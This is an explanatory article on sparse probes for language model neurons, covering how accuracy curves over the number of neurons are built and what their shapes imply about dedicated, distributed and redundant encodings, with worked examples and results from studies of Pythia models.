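# How Probe Accuracy Changes with the Number of Neurons Allowed, and What That Shows about Distributed Encoding

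## What a sparse probe is and how the accuracy curve is made

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that detects some property of a neural network's input while reading only a few of the network's internal units. Researchers use sparse probes mostly on large language models, to find out how those models encode properties of a text. For example, a model that continues French text in French must carry an internal signal that separates French from other languages. A single unit might carry that signal, in which case a researcher can study it alone, or several hundred units might carry it jointly, so that inspecting them one at a time would be misleading. Researchers plot a probe's score against the number of units it may read, and use the shape of the curve as evidence about which of these arrangements the model has learned.

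### Neurons and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. The MLP multiplies what it reads by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to write back. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one entry of the vector between those two matrices, just after the nonlinearity. Its activation is the number it takes on a given token:

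$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $\gamma$ a normalisation step, and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity, which acts on each entry separately. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two such vectors entry by entry. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) takes the entries of that product as the neurons.

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a finished model's activations to predict a label the researcher supplies. A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. A dense probe may put weight on every neuron in the layer, so a high score shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero weights, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained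 such probes for more than 100 features, meaning properties of the input that most people would recognise, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The idea of letting $k$ grow is older. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, describe it as already common practice to rank the units of a representation by their relevance to a linguistic attribute and then train a classifier on the top $k$ for increasing $k$. Their units were the 768 entries of a word's representation in multilingual BERT, an earlier language model, rather than MLP neurons.

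### From labelled text to a curve

The procedure starts with labelled examples. For languages, Gurnee and colleagues took passages of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and turned each language into a yes-or-no task, such as French against everything else. Because language is a property of the whole passage, they averaged each neuron's activation over its tokens. For a two-word compound such as "social security", they read the activations at the last token only. The positive examples for the compound were 2,000 short sequences ending in it. The negative examples were 4,000 sequences ending in the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by something else.

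What a probe can be said to detect depends on its negative examples. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random tokens may select a neuron for people, since few random tokens name anyone. If the negatives are other people's names, the probe may instead select a neuron for political content in general.

Running the model over $n$ examples yields a table $X$ with $n$ rows and one column for each of the layer's $d$ neurons. The next step gives every neuron a score, the absolute difference between its average activation on the positive examples $P$ and on the negative examples $N$:

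$$s_j = \left|\,\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}\,\right|, \qquad \mu_j^{+} = \frac{\sum_{i\in P} X_{ij}}{|P|}, \qquad \mu_j^{-} = \frac{\sum_{i\in N} X_{ij}}{|N|}$$

A neuron that averages 2.1 on French passages and 0.1 on the rest scores 2.0. One that averages 0.4 on French passages and 0.9 on the rest scores 0.5, because the score is the absolute difference and so also counts drops in activation when the feature appears. Antverg and Belinkov introduced this ranking as Probeless, because it needs only averages and a sort, with no classifier.

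The researcher then keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores instead of searching every possible subset. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, and there are many to search. Pythia 6.9B, the largest of the seven models that Gurnee and colleagues probed, has 16,384 neurons in each layer, which makes about 134 million possible pairs and more than 700 billion triples. They also tried other selection rules, including one whose choice can be proved optimal when $k$ is small, and the rule can affect the curve.

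On the chosen set $S_k$ the researcher trains a fresh logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the $k$ activations into a probability that the feature is present:

$$p(\text{feature} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(b + \sum_{j \in S_k} w_j x_j)\big)}$$

Retraining matters because the mean differences only rank the neurons and give little information about how to combine them. The fitted weights can be negative, so one neuron's activation can offset another's false positives. At $k=1$, the probe amounts to a threshold on a single neuron's activation.

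Finally, the researcher scores the probe on examples not used in training and repeats the whole process for other values of $k$. Herbst and colleagues hold back 25% of the data and double $k$ from 1 up to 64. When Gurnee and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they went from 256 down to 1, using a selection rule that drops the neurons with the smallest weights at each step and retrains on the rest. With the mean-difference ranking, the sets are nested, so the best four neurons include the best two, and increasing $k$ only adds neurons. The published curves usually give the score from the best layer, averaged over a family of related features.

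### Precision, recall and F1

Although the usual name is an accuracy curve, the score on its vertical axis is in most studies F1. A probe's decisions on the held-out examples fall into true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives. Precision is the share of the probe's positive calls that are right, recall is the share of real positives that it catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

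$$\text{PR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{RE} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{PR} \cdot \text{RE}}{\text{PR}+\text{RE}}$$

Suppose that 110 of 1,000 held-out passages are French and that a probe flags 120 passages as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall about 0.82 and its F1 about 0.78. Its plain accuracy is 95%, but that overstates how well the probe does, since a probe that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 89% and an F1 of zero.

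F1 also has a baseline, however, which depends on the share of positive examples, $q$. A probe that flags every passage has perfect recall and an F1 of $2q/(1+q)$. This is about 0.20 when 11% of the examples are positive and 0.67 when half of them are. An F1 of 0.7 is therefore well above the baseline on the French task but only slightly above it on a balanced one.

It also helps to look at precision and recall separately. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the chosen neurons also activate for other things, or that the model represents something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that the model represents something narrower, such as French nouns when the label was French.

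### Kinds of code

Four terms describe what the curve is meant to reveal. A monosemantic, or dedicated, neuron activates for one feature and nothing unrelated to it. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. A distributed representation encodes a feature as a combination of several neurons. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

A little algebra makes the relations clearer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work with the hypothesis that features correspond to directions, so that a layer's activations are a sum

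$$a = \sum_f x_f\, w_f$$

in which $x_f$ measures how strongly feature $f$ is present and $w_f$ is its direction in the space of neurons. If $w_f$ has one non-zero entry, the feature sits in one neuron. If it has more, the representation is distributed, and Gurnee and colleagues stress how wide that category is: it runs from two to five neurons, through 10–20% of a layer, to all of it. When there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues use the word interference for this noise. They argue that a network can afford it when each feature is rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

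Gurnee and colleagues classify these notions as local or global by what it takes to demonstrate them. Monosemanticity and polysemanticity are local because they concern a single neuron, and so is distributed representation, which concerns a single feature. Superposition is global because showing it conclusively requires identifying more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. An accuracy curve covers only one feature, so no single curve can show this.

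Polysemantic neurons, distributed features and superposition also don't always occur together. Take a layer of two neurons and two features, where feature A raises the neurons by 2 and 1, and feature B raises them by 1 and 2. Both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed, but the layer is not in superposition because it has no more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues describe the opposite case, with 100 imagined neurons that each activate for one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. That layer is in superposition because it holds 200 features in 100 neurons, but each feature is still in a single neuron, and the rest of the network can use the context to tell which of that neuron's two features is present. Superposition always produces some polysemantic neurons, because there are more features than neurons, and it makes distributed features likely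 but not certain.

A distributed code can also arise from composition, where a feature is a union or an intersection of simpler features that have their own neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to distinguish composition from superposition. For four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each pair. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents "green square" by activating two of them at once. Four on-off neurons could give all sixteen pairs distinct patterns, which is the most extreme form of superposition. Both smaller codes use several neurons to represent an object, but only the compositional code gives each neuron a meaning that a person could name.

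### Why the method reads MLP neurons

Any claim about single neurons assumes that the neuron is a sensible unit. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, and rotating the coordinates so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones would lose no information. After the rotation, a dense probe could adjust its weights and do as well as before, but a 1-sparse probe could not. The curve therefore depends on the choice of axes, and it is evidence about the model only if something about the model makes those axes special. Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for those axes.

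The residual stream lacks such axes, at least in theory. Everything that reads from it does so through a weight matrix $W$. Rotate the stream by a matrix $R$, replace each reading matrix by $WR^\top$, and since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$(W R^\top)(R h) = W h.$$

If the output of every component that writes to the residual stream is rotated in the same way, every coordinate of the stream changes, but the model computes exactly what it did before. *ARO* (2026) points out that this symmetry is exact for transformers with RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, provided that the embeddings, all layers and the output head share the same rotation $R$. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that a feature in an arbitrary direction therefore puts only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude on each coordinate, where $d$ is the width of the stream.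 In Pythia 6.9B, whose stream is 4,096 entries wide, that is 1/64. An accuracy curve over those coordinates could look distributed for every feature merely because the axes are arbitrary.

Inside the MLP, the nonlinearity breaks the symmetry. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the two orders give different results, we can't rotate the neurons and absorb the change elsewhere, as we can with the residual stream.

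Experiments also support this. Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best single neurons for detecting compound words predicted better than the 50 best single axes after a random mixing of the same activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units in Llama 3.1 8B that control whether a verb agrees with its subject. The sets they found among MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those among MLP outputs, which come after the second matrix and so share the residual stream's coordinates. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

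The coordinates of the residual stream are less arbitrary in trained models than the theory predicts. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They ruled out normalisation and numerical precision as causes, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam. A side effect of the training algorithm gives little reason to expect one feature per coordinate.

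A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons. It makes training more likely to align them, while superposition makes alignment less likely. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron has a meaning.

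## What curve each kind of code predicts

If MLP neurons are sensible units to count, we can predict the accuracy-versus-k curve that each kind of code should produce. The calculation comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. It starts from how much a neuron's activations differ between texts with and without the feature.

### Separation and accuracy

Suppose that half of the examples contain the feature, and that within each half a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The neuron's separation is

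$$d_j = \frac{|\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j^{-}|}{\sigma_j}$$

The separation is the mean-difference score from the ranking step divided by the neuron's standard deviation. A neuron with a mean difference of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4 has a separation of 0.5, while one with a mean difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a separation of 3. Mean-difference ranking would put the first neuron ahead, although the second is a much better detector.

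The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, $d_j/2$ standard deviations from each. The share of examples on the correct side is therefore $\Phi(d_j/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the same relation in reverse, with the separation $d_j$ equal to twice the z-score of the best accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 0.84 corresponds to a separation of 2.

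A linear probe on $k$ neurons turns their activations into one weighted sum, which has a separation $D_k$ of its own. If the neurons vary independently within each class and the probe weights them in the best way, the squares of their separations add up:

$$D_k^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j^2, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(D_k/2)$$

Summing $k$ equal neurons multiplies the difference between the means by $k$ but the standard deviation only by $\sqrt{k}$, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The separation therefore grows as $\sqrt{k}$, and its square grows in proportion to $k$.

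With balanced classes and a threshold at the midpoint, false positives and false negatives are equally common, so precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are equal.

### Three codes with the same total

Consider three layers in which the informative neurons together reach $D = 4$, so that a dense probe would score 0.977 on all of them. In the first, one dedicated neuron has a separation of 4. In the second, 64 neurons have a separation of 0.5 each, and $64 \times 0.25 = 16 = 4^2$. In the third, one neuron has a separation of 3 and 28 others have 0.5 each, and $9 + 28 \times 0.25 = 16$. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from any model. When a researcher adds the best neurons first, the accuracies are:

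| k | One dedicated neuron | 64 equal neurons | One strong and 28 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.977 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 29 | 0.977 | 0.91 | 0.977 |
| 64 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The dedicated neuron gives a flat line because further neurons add no information. With the 64 equal neurons, accuracy climbs over a long range of $k$. On a linear axis, the climb is steep at first and then levels off. Studies that double $k$ at each step usually space those steps evenly, and on that axis accuracy rises steadily, by 4 to 8 percentage points per doubling.

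In the mixed code, the 28 weak neurons contribute 7 of the 16 units of squared separation, or 44%, but they raise accuracy by less than five points from its starting value of 0.93. The curve therefore looks much like that of a dedicated neuron with a little help. The gain is small because accuracy is already near its maximum. Even doubling the separation from 4 to 8 would raise it by only about two points.

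Converting each accuracy back into a squared separation makes the differences clearer. The dedicated code stays at 16, the even code gains 0.25 per neuron, and the mixed code jumps to 9 and then gains 0.25 per neuron. Accuracy can also obscure linear growth in recordings of real neurons. When Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, removed the shared noise from recordings of mouse neurons, the information grew linearly with the number of neurons, but the fraction of correct decisions still levelled off.

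Class balance also changes the curve. Suppose only 11% of the examples are positive, as in the French task, and the probe uses the threshold that makes the fewest errors. The strong neuron in the mixed code has an F1 of 0.83 and all 29 neurons together reach 0.94, so the gain is 11 points instead of less than five. A probe on 16 of the 64 equal neurons has an F1 of only 0.59, compared with 0.84 on balanced data. The activations are equally well separated in both cases, so readers can't directly compare the steepness of F1 curves from studies with different shares of positives.

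The normal distributions are also a simplification. MLP nonlinearities squash negative inputs to zero or near it, so activations are often skewed, and their spread can differ between the classes. When a single neuron's spread differs between the classes, *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* derives an optimal rule with two cut-offs, which can tell the classes apart even if their means are equal. A 1-sparse linear probe has only one cut-off, so it gains almost nothing from a neuron with equal means and unequal spreads. The formula also assumes that extra neurons help by averaging away noise, but a feature that is a union of narrower features can produce a gradual rise in accuracy without any noise.

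### Shared noise and redundant copies

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A language model normally computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, so "noise" here means variation from one text to another within a class. Much of it comes from other features of the texts, and one such feature can drive many neurons at once. The general formula allows for this:

$$D^2 = \Delta\mu^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

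Here $\Delta\mu$ lists the mean differences of the $k$ neurons, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix within a class, which records how much each neuron varies and how far each pair varies together. If the neurons are independent, $\Sigma$ has entries only on its diagonal and the formula reduces to the sum of squares. For two neurons whose noise has correlation $\rho$, it becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

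where $d_1$ and $d_2$ now keep their signs, positive if the feature raises the activation and negative if it lowers it.

If both neurons have the same separation $d$, this simplifies to $2d^2/(1+\rho)$. An uncorrelated second neuron doubles the squared separation, while one with a correlation of 0.5 raises it by only a third. As $\rho$ approaches , 1, the total approaches $d^2$, the value for the first neuron alone. An exact copy adds nothing because its errors fall on the same texts as the original's, so averaging the two doesn't cancel them.

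A neuron can also be useful alone and worthless in company. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, derive what one more neuron contributes to a population. In the notation used here, their result is

$$D_{k+1}^2 = D_k^2 + \frac{\left(\delta - c^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}\Delta\mu_k\right)^2}{v - c^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}c}$$

where $\delta$ is the new neuron's mean difference, $v$ its variance and $c$ its covariances with the neurons already in the probe. The term subtracted from $\delta$ is the mean difference that those covariances would lead us to expect, and only a departure from it adds to the separation. With two neurons, the gain is zero whenever $d_2 = \rho d_1$. Take a first neuron with a separation of 3 and a second with a separation of 1.5, whose noise has a correlation of 0.5. The second neuron scores 0.77 by itself,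 but adding it to the first leaves the accuracy at 0.93.

Conversely, a neuron that is useless alone can improve a probe. If a neuron's average activation is the same with and without the feature, it has a separation of zero and scores 0.50 alone. But if its noise has a correlation of 0.6 with the strong neuron's noise, the probe can use it to estimate and subtract that noise, which raises the total separation from 3 to 3.75 and the accuracy from 0.93 to 0.97. Mean-difference ranking gives this neuron a score of zero, so a curve built on that ranking will leave out the gain. The more elaborate selection rules that Gurnee and colleagues tried would probably leave it out too, since those rules first use the mean difference to shorten the list of candidates.

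With many neurons, shared noise puts a ceiling on the curve. Let $k$ neurons have the same separation $d$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair:

$$D_k^2 = \frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{d^2}{\rho} \quad \text{as } k \text{ grows}$$

Giving the 64 equal neurons a correlation of only 0.1 lowers accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 at $k$ = 4, from 0.84 to 0.74 at $k$ = 16, and from 0.977 to 0.77 at $k$ = 64. Accuracy could not exceed 0.79 with any number of such neurons. All the neurons carry the feature equally well, but the curve flattens early because the later ones add mostly redundant information. An early plateau therefore does not prove that the remaining neurons lack the signal.

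Strong redundancy can be hard to tell from a dedicated neuron. When fifty neurons each have a separation of 3 and their pairwise correlations are 0.95, probe accuracy is 0.933 at $k=1$ and 0.938 at $k=50$. One neuron with a separation of 3 in an otherwise uninformative layer gives nearly the same curve. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can exclude the best neuron and fit the probe again. Accuracy falls to chance if that neuron was the only informative one, and hardly changes if the layer has fifty near-copies.

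Not all shared noise sets a ceiling. According to Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, the harmful kind changes the neurons' activations in the same proportions as the signal does, so that no weighting can separate the two. If $D_0$ is the separation without this component and $\varepsilon$ its strength, then

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{\top}, \qquad D^2 = \frac{D_0^2}{1+\varepsilon D_0^2} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

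The example of equally correlated neurons is a special case with $\varepsilon = \rho/d^2$. If features are directions in the space of neurons, as Elhage and colleagues suppose, the same thing happens when another feature has the same direction as the probed feature. If the directions differ, the probe's weights can cancel at least part of the interference.

### Randomly chosen neurons

So far the probe has received the best neurons first. The table below compares this with giving it $k$ neurons at random and averaging the scores over many draws. It covers the three codes and assumes independent noise and a layer of 64 neurons. Each entry shows the score for the best $k$ neurons before the slash and the average for random ones after it.

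| k | One dedicated neuron | 64 equal neurons | One strong and 28 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.98 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

The random curve rises for every code, even when a single neuron carries all the information. In that case, a draw scores 0.977 if it includes that neuron and 0.50 if it doesn't. The chance of including it is $k/64$, so the average score rises linearly with $k$. More generally, the squared separation of $k$ neurons drawn at random from a layer of $m$ independent ones averages $k/m$ of the layer's total, however concentrated the code is.

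The gap between the two curves is therefore the evidence about sparsity. When the code spreads evenly over the layer, there is no gap, because all neurons are equally informative. With a dedicated neuron, the gap starts as wide as it can be. The comparison also reveals redundant copies. If 50 of the layer's 64 neurons are near-copies with a separation of 3, a single random neuron scores 0.84 on average, compared with 0.51 if only one such neuron exists.

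The comparison is even clearer in a large layer. If 64 neurons are drawn at random from a 16,384-neuron layer of Pythia 6.9B, any particular neuron has a 0.4% chance of being included, so for a feature with only one informative neuron, average accuracy across draws would be about 0.50. A clearly higher average means a sizeable share of the layer carries some signal. If all 16,384 neurons had independent noise and a separation of 0.5, a probe using any 64 of them would have an accuracy of 0.977.

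Image models provide a real example of this. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) tested random subsets of a layer in ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. Many subsets, if large enough, performed about as well as the whole layer on a variety of other tasks. In a version of the network trained to resist adversarial images, a random 10% of the neurons gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full layer's on a standard index. For tasks like these, a high score from a small set of selected neurons would be weak evidence of a sparse code.

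### Neuron-dropping curves in neuroscience

Neuroscientists drew curves of this kind to answer the same question long before anyone probed language models. Gurnee and colleagues compare monosemantic neurons to local coding, in which a brain cell responds to one very specific stimulus, such as pictures of Jennifer Aniston. They liken superposition to sparse coding, in which a subset of cells represents a stimulus, and the need for a full layer to population coding, in which the response of a whole brain region matters.

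The usual neuroscience version is the neuron-dropping curve. Researchers record many cells at once, train a decoder to recover something such as the position of a hand, and remove cells at random until one is left. Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, used simulated cells to show how such curves can mislead. Each cell's firing rate mixed the signal, its own noise and noise common to all cells. When only one cell in 50 carried any signal, the average curve still rose gradually. Lebedev therefore recommended also publishing a ranked curve, which adds the best cells first, and a plot of each cell's individual contribution. A sparse probe's accuracy-versus-k curve is a ranked curve in this sense.

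His second warning is that a plateau can result from overlap between draws. When he drew cells at random from a fixed sample of 50, the curve seemed to level off as the draws approached the full sample, because any two draws of 49 cells share at least 48. When he drew from 5,000 cells with the same statistics, decoding kept improving well beyond 50. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* describes a recent analysis that stops at 120 neurons to avoid this problem, with 500 random draws at each size.

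Ranked curves depend on the size of the population. In the same simulations, the best 30 to 50 cells did practically as well as the entire population, whether it had 50, 500 or 5,000 cells. But the best cells out of 5,000 outperformed the best out of 500, because a larger pool offers more to choose from. The same should hold for MLP layers, so a higher score at small $k$ in a wider layer need not mean that the layer concentrates the feature more.

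The neuroscience paper *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory* uses a method very close in form to sparse probing. It applies logistic regression to 2 to 100 randomly chosen neurons to detect when an animal is receiving a conditioned stimulus. It then fits the held-out F1 scores with the curve $y = bn/(a+n)$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $b$ is the expected score with infinitely many. The formula for equally correlated neurons has the same shape, but it describes squared separation. F1 cannot exceed 1, so it levels off even when the noise is independent, and a good fit to F1 is not by itself evidence of shared noise.

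Researchers still disagree about whether shared noise limits how much a large population of neurons can encode. Kafashan and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were watching moving stripes. They measured how well the neurons distinguished two directions of motion, using a quantity closely related to squared separation, and found that it grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise but leaves each neuron's own responses intact, the growth became linear. A model with a ceiling fitted the original data better than one without, and they estimated that it would take tens of thousands of neurons to reach 95% of the maximum.

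They also compared different orders for adding neurons. When they added the most useful neuron at each step, they recovered 90% of the information about one pair of directions from about 30% of the recorded neurons. The same neurons gave only about 55% for a neighbouring pair, and no order did significantly better than a random one across all the directions. A code can therefore look moderately sparse for one distinction even when no subset of the population is especially informative across all of them.

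Moosavi and colleagues dispute the ceiling. They reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice and concluded that information grows more slowly than the number of neurons but without limit. Some of the strongest shared noise lay partly along the signal, but not enough to stop the growth. They add that a saturating formula can fit data from a limited number of neurons very well even when no ceiling exists. An earlier study's method, which keeps only part of the population's variation, produced a ceiling when they applied it to simulated neurons that had none.

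This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can record every cell in the visual cortex, and both sides have to extrapolate. Researchers who study language models can read every neuron in a layer, so if a sparse-probe curve flattens at $k=64$, they can train a dense probe on the same examples and measure how much accuracy the other neurons add.

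## Measured curves for different features in language models

Gurnee and colleagues established sparse probing of MLP neurons, and researchers in 2026 still follow much of their procedure. The study used Pythia models that are now old and small, so its scores may not carry over to current models. It remains the widest comparison of different kinds of feature under one method.

### Ten collections of features

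Gurnee and colleagues grouped their features into ten collections. The last column below gives the F1 of a probe that labels every example positive, calculated from the share of positive examples.

| Collection | Features | Activations the probe reads | Positive share | F1 if always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 9 | average over a passage | 11% | 0.20 |
| Programming language | 9 | average over a file excerpt | 11% | 0.20 |
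| Source of the document | 9 | average over a passage | 11% | 0.20 |
| Part of speech | 16 | one token | 20% | 0.33 |
| Grammatical dependency | 29 | one token | 20% | 0.33 |
| Morphology, such as verb tense | 22 | one token | 20% | 0.33 |
| Plain text, such as capitals or digits | 11 | one token | 26% | 0.41 |
| LaTeX, such as "inside a subscript" | 14 | one token | 26% | 0.41 |
| Compound words | 21 | last token of the compound | 20% | 0.33 |
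| Facts about people | 17 | tokens of the surname | 17–50% | 0.29–0.67 |

The dataset of facts about people took the most care to build. The researchers took each person's gender, occupation and other attributes from Wikidata, then searched part of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, for passages that mention the person's name. No name appears more than three times, which stops a probe from scoring well by recognising a few famous people. The probe reads only the surname because a first name often reveals the person's gender.

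For each model, feature and layer, the researchers shortlisted the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. They then trained probes with balanced class weights, so that the rarer positive examples counted as much in total as the negatives, and reported the layer with the best held-out score. One experiment swept $k$ from 256 down to 1, and another compared rules for selecting neurons for $k$ from 1 to 8.

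### Average scores from one to eight neurons

The second experiment produced F1 scores for six selection rules, averaged over all models and features. The table below gives four of them:

| k | Mean difference | Largest weights in a penalised dense probe | Optimal sparse probing | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.663 |
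| 4 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.712 |
| 6 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.729 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.755 |

Optimal sparse probing searches for the subset of neurons that fits the training data best. It still falls slightly behind the penalised dense probe from $k=6$ onwards, probably because Gurnee and colleagues limited the search to 50 candidate neurons and stopped it after a minute.

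With mean-difference selection, adding a second neuron raises the probe's score by 0.025, and adding the next six raises it by another 0.033 in total. A probe using one selected neuron does better than one using eight random neurons, so the average feature is not encoded perfectly evenly across neurons.

However, random neurons score surprisingly high. A single random neuron reaches 0.573, while a probe that always answered "yes" would average about 0.33 over these collections. Taking the best of up to 32 layers accounts for part of this, and the shortlist may also contribute. Gurnee and colleagues describe the shortlist as a first step in all their experiments. If they applied it to the random neurons too, those neurons came from the 1,024 most responsive, which is half of a layer in the smallest model and a sixteenth of a layer in the largest. Neurons drawn from the whole layer would then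 score lower, and the gap between selected and random neurons would be wider than the table shows.

The average curve can also have a large first step followed by a small rise when most features don't follow that pattern. If 80% of the features score 0.95 at every $k$ and the other 20% climb from 0.36 to 0.65, the average goes from 0.832 to 0.890, as with mean-difference selection. The average would be the same if every feature followed the average curve, but then every feature would have a fairly good single neuron, whereas a fifth of the features in this example have none.

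The table also doesn't include a dense probe. The scores are still rising slowly at $k=8$, and without the score for the full layer we can't tell how much of the available signal the first neuron supplied.

### Context, words, grammar and people

An average can hide differences between kinds of feature, so we compare their curves separately. Gurnee and colleagues published these curves as plots without a table of scores, so the comparison relies mainly on the patterns they describe.

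Context features, such as the language of a passage or the programming language of a file, have curves closest to the flat line that a dedicated neuron would produce. The researchers often found one neuron that activates almost only in the right context, although some context features have such a neuron only in the larger models. HTML and XML had the lowest scores among the programming languages. Files in those formats contain a lot of ordinary text, so the label describes many of their tokens poorly.

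Averaging over a passage makes features such as language easier to detect. If a neuron has a separation of only 0.2 on a single token, and its noise is independent from token to token, its average over 400 tokens has a separation of $0.2 \times \sqrt{400} = 4$. Real tokens from one passage share a topic and a style, so the true gain is smaller, but there is no such gain for features that the probe must detect from one token. Part of the contrast between languages and parts of speech could therefore come from how the researchers built the datasets. However, they also recorded the context neurons token by token, and the neurons they display still distinguish the contexts on single tokens.

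Compound words also have high scores at $k=1$, but for a different reason. Many individual neurons separated each compound almost perfectly from the negative examples, which contained only one of its two words. These neurons also activated for many unrelated phrases that the probe never saw. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, one to five neurons usually stood out for a given compound, but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores.

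When one neuron is already that good, F1 has little room to rise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also plotted the probe's logistic loss, which keeps falling as the probe assigns higher probability to correct answers. The loss fell as a power of $k$ up to a certain $k$, then stopped falling. They suggest this point might be the number of neurons the model uses for the compound. If so, an F1 curve alone would greatly underestimate that number.

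Grammatical features show how a mismatch between the label and the model's own categories can lower the score at $k=1$. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs selected a neuron with high recall but low precision, because it activates on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A probe for verbs in general selected a neuron with high precision but low recall, which activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A second neuron could improve either probe by helping it exclude the extra words or include the missing ones, even if each neuron has a coherent meaning of its own.

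The larger models have single neurons that predict a person's gender, whether the person is alive, or which sport an athlete plays. Here too, a neuron that predicts a label may be responding to something else. The neurons for types of athlete respond to words about the sport in general, and the one for ice hockey players seems to be a neuron for Canadian things. F1 scores on this collection also have to be interpreted carefully, because the baseline is already 0.67 for gender, life status and political party.

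### Falsehoods and affixes

Two kinds of feature did not appear to be sparsely represented. For the first, Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes limited to a few neurons did poorly, and performance kept improving until about $k=1{,}024$, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer.

The researchers doubt that even the larger probe detected falsehood itself. False completions are also unexpected, so the probe may have picked up some pattern of confusion that accompanies surprising text. The figure of 1,024 neurons also calls for caution because it equals the size of the shortlist used elsewhere. If the researchers shortlisted neurons the same way here, no probe could have used more than 1,024, and the gains may have stopped there only because there were no more candidates to add.

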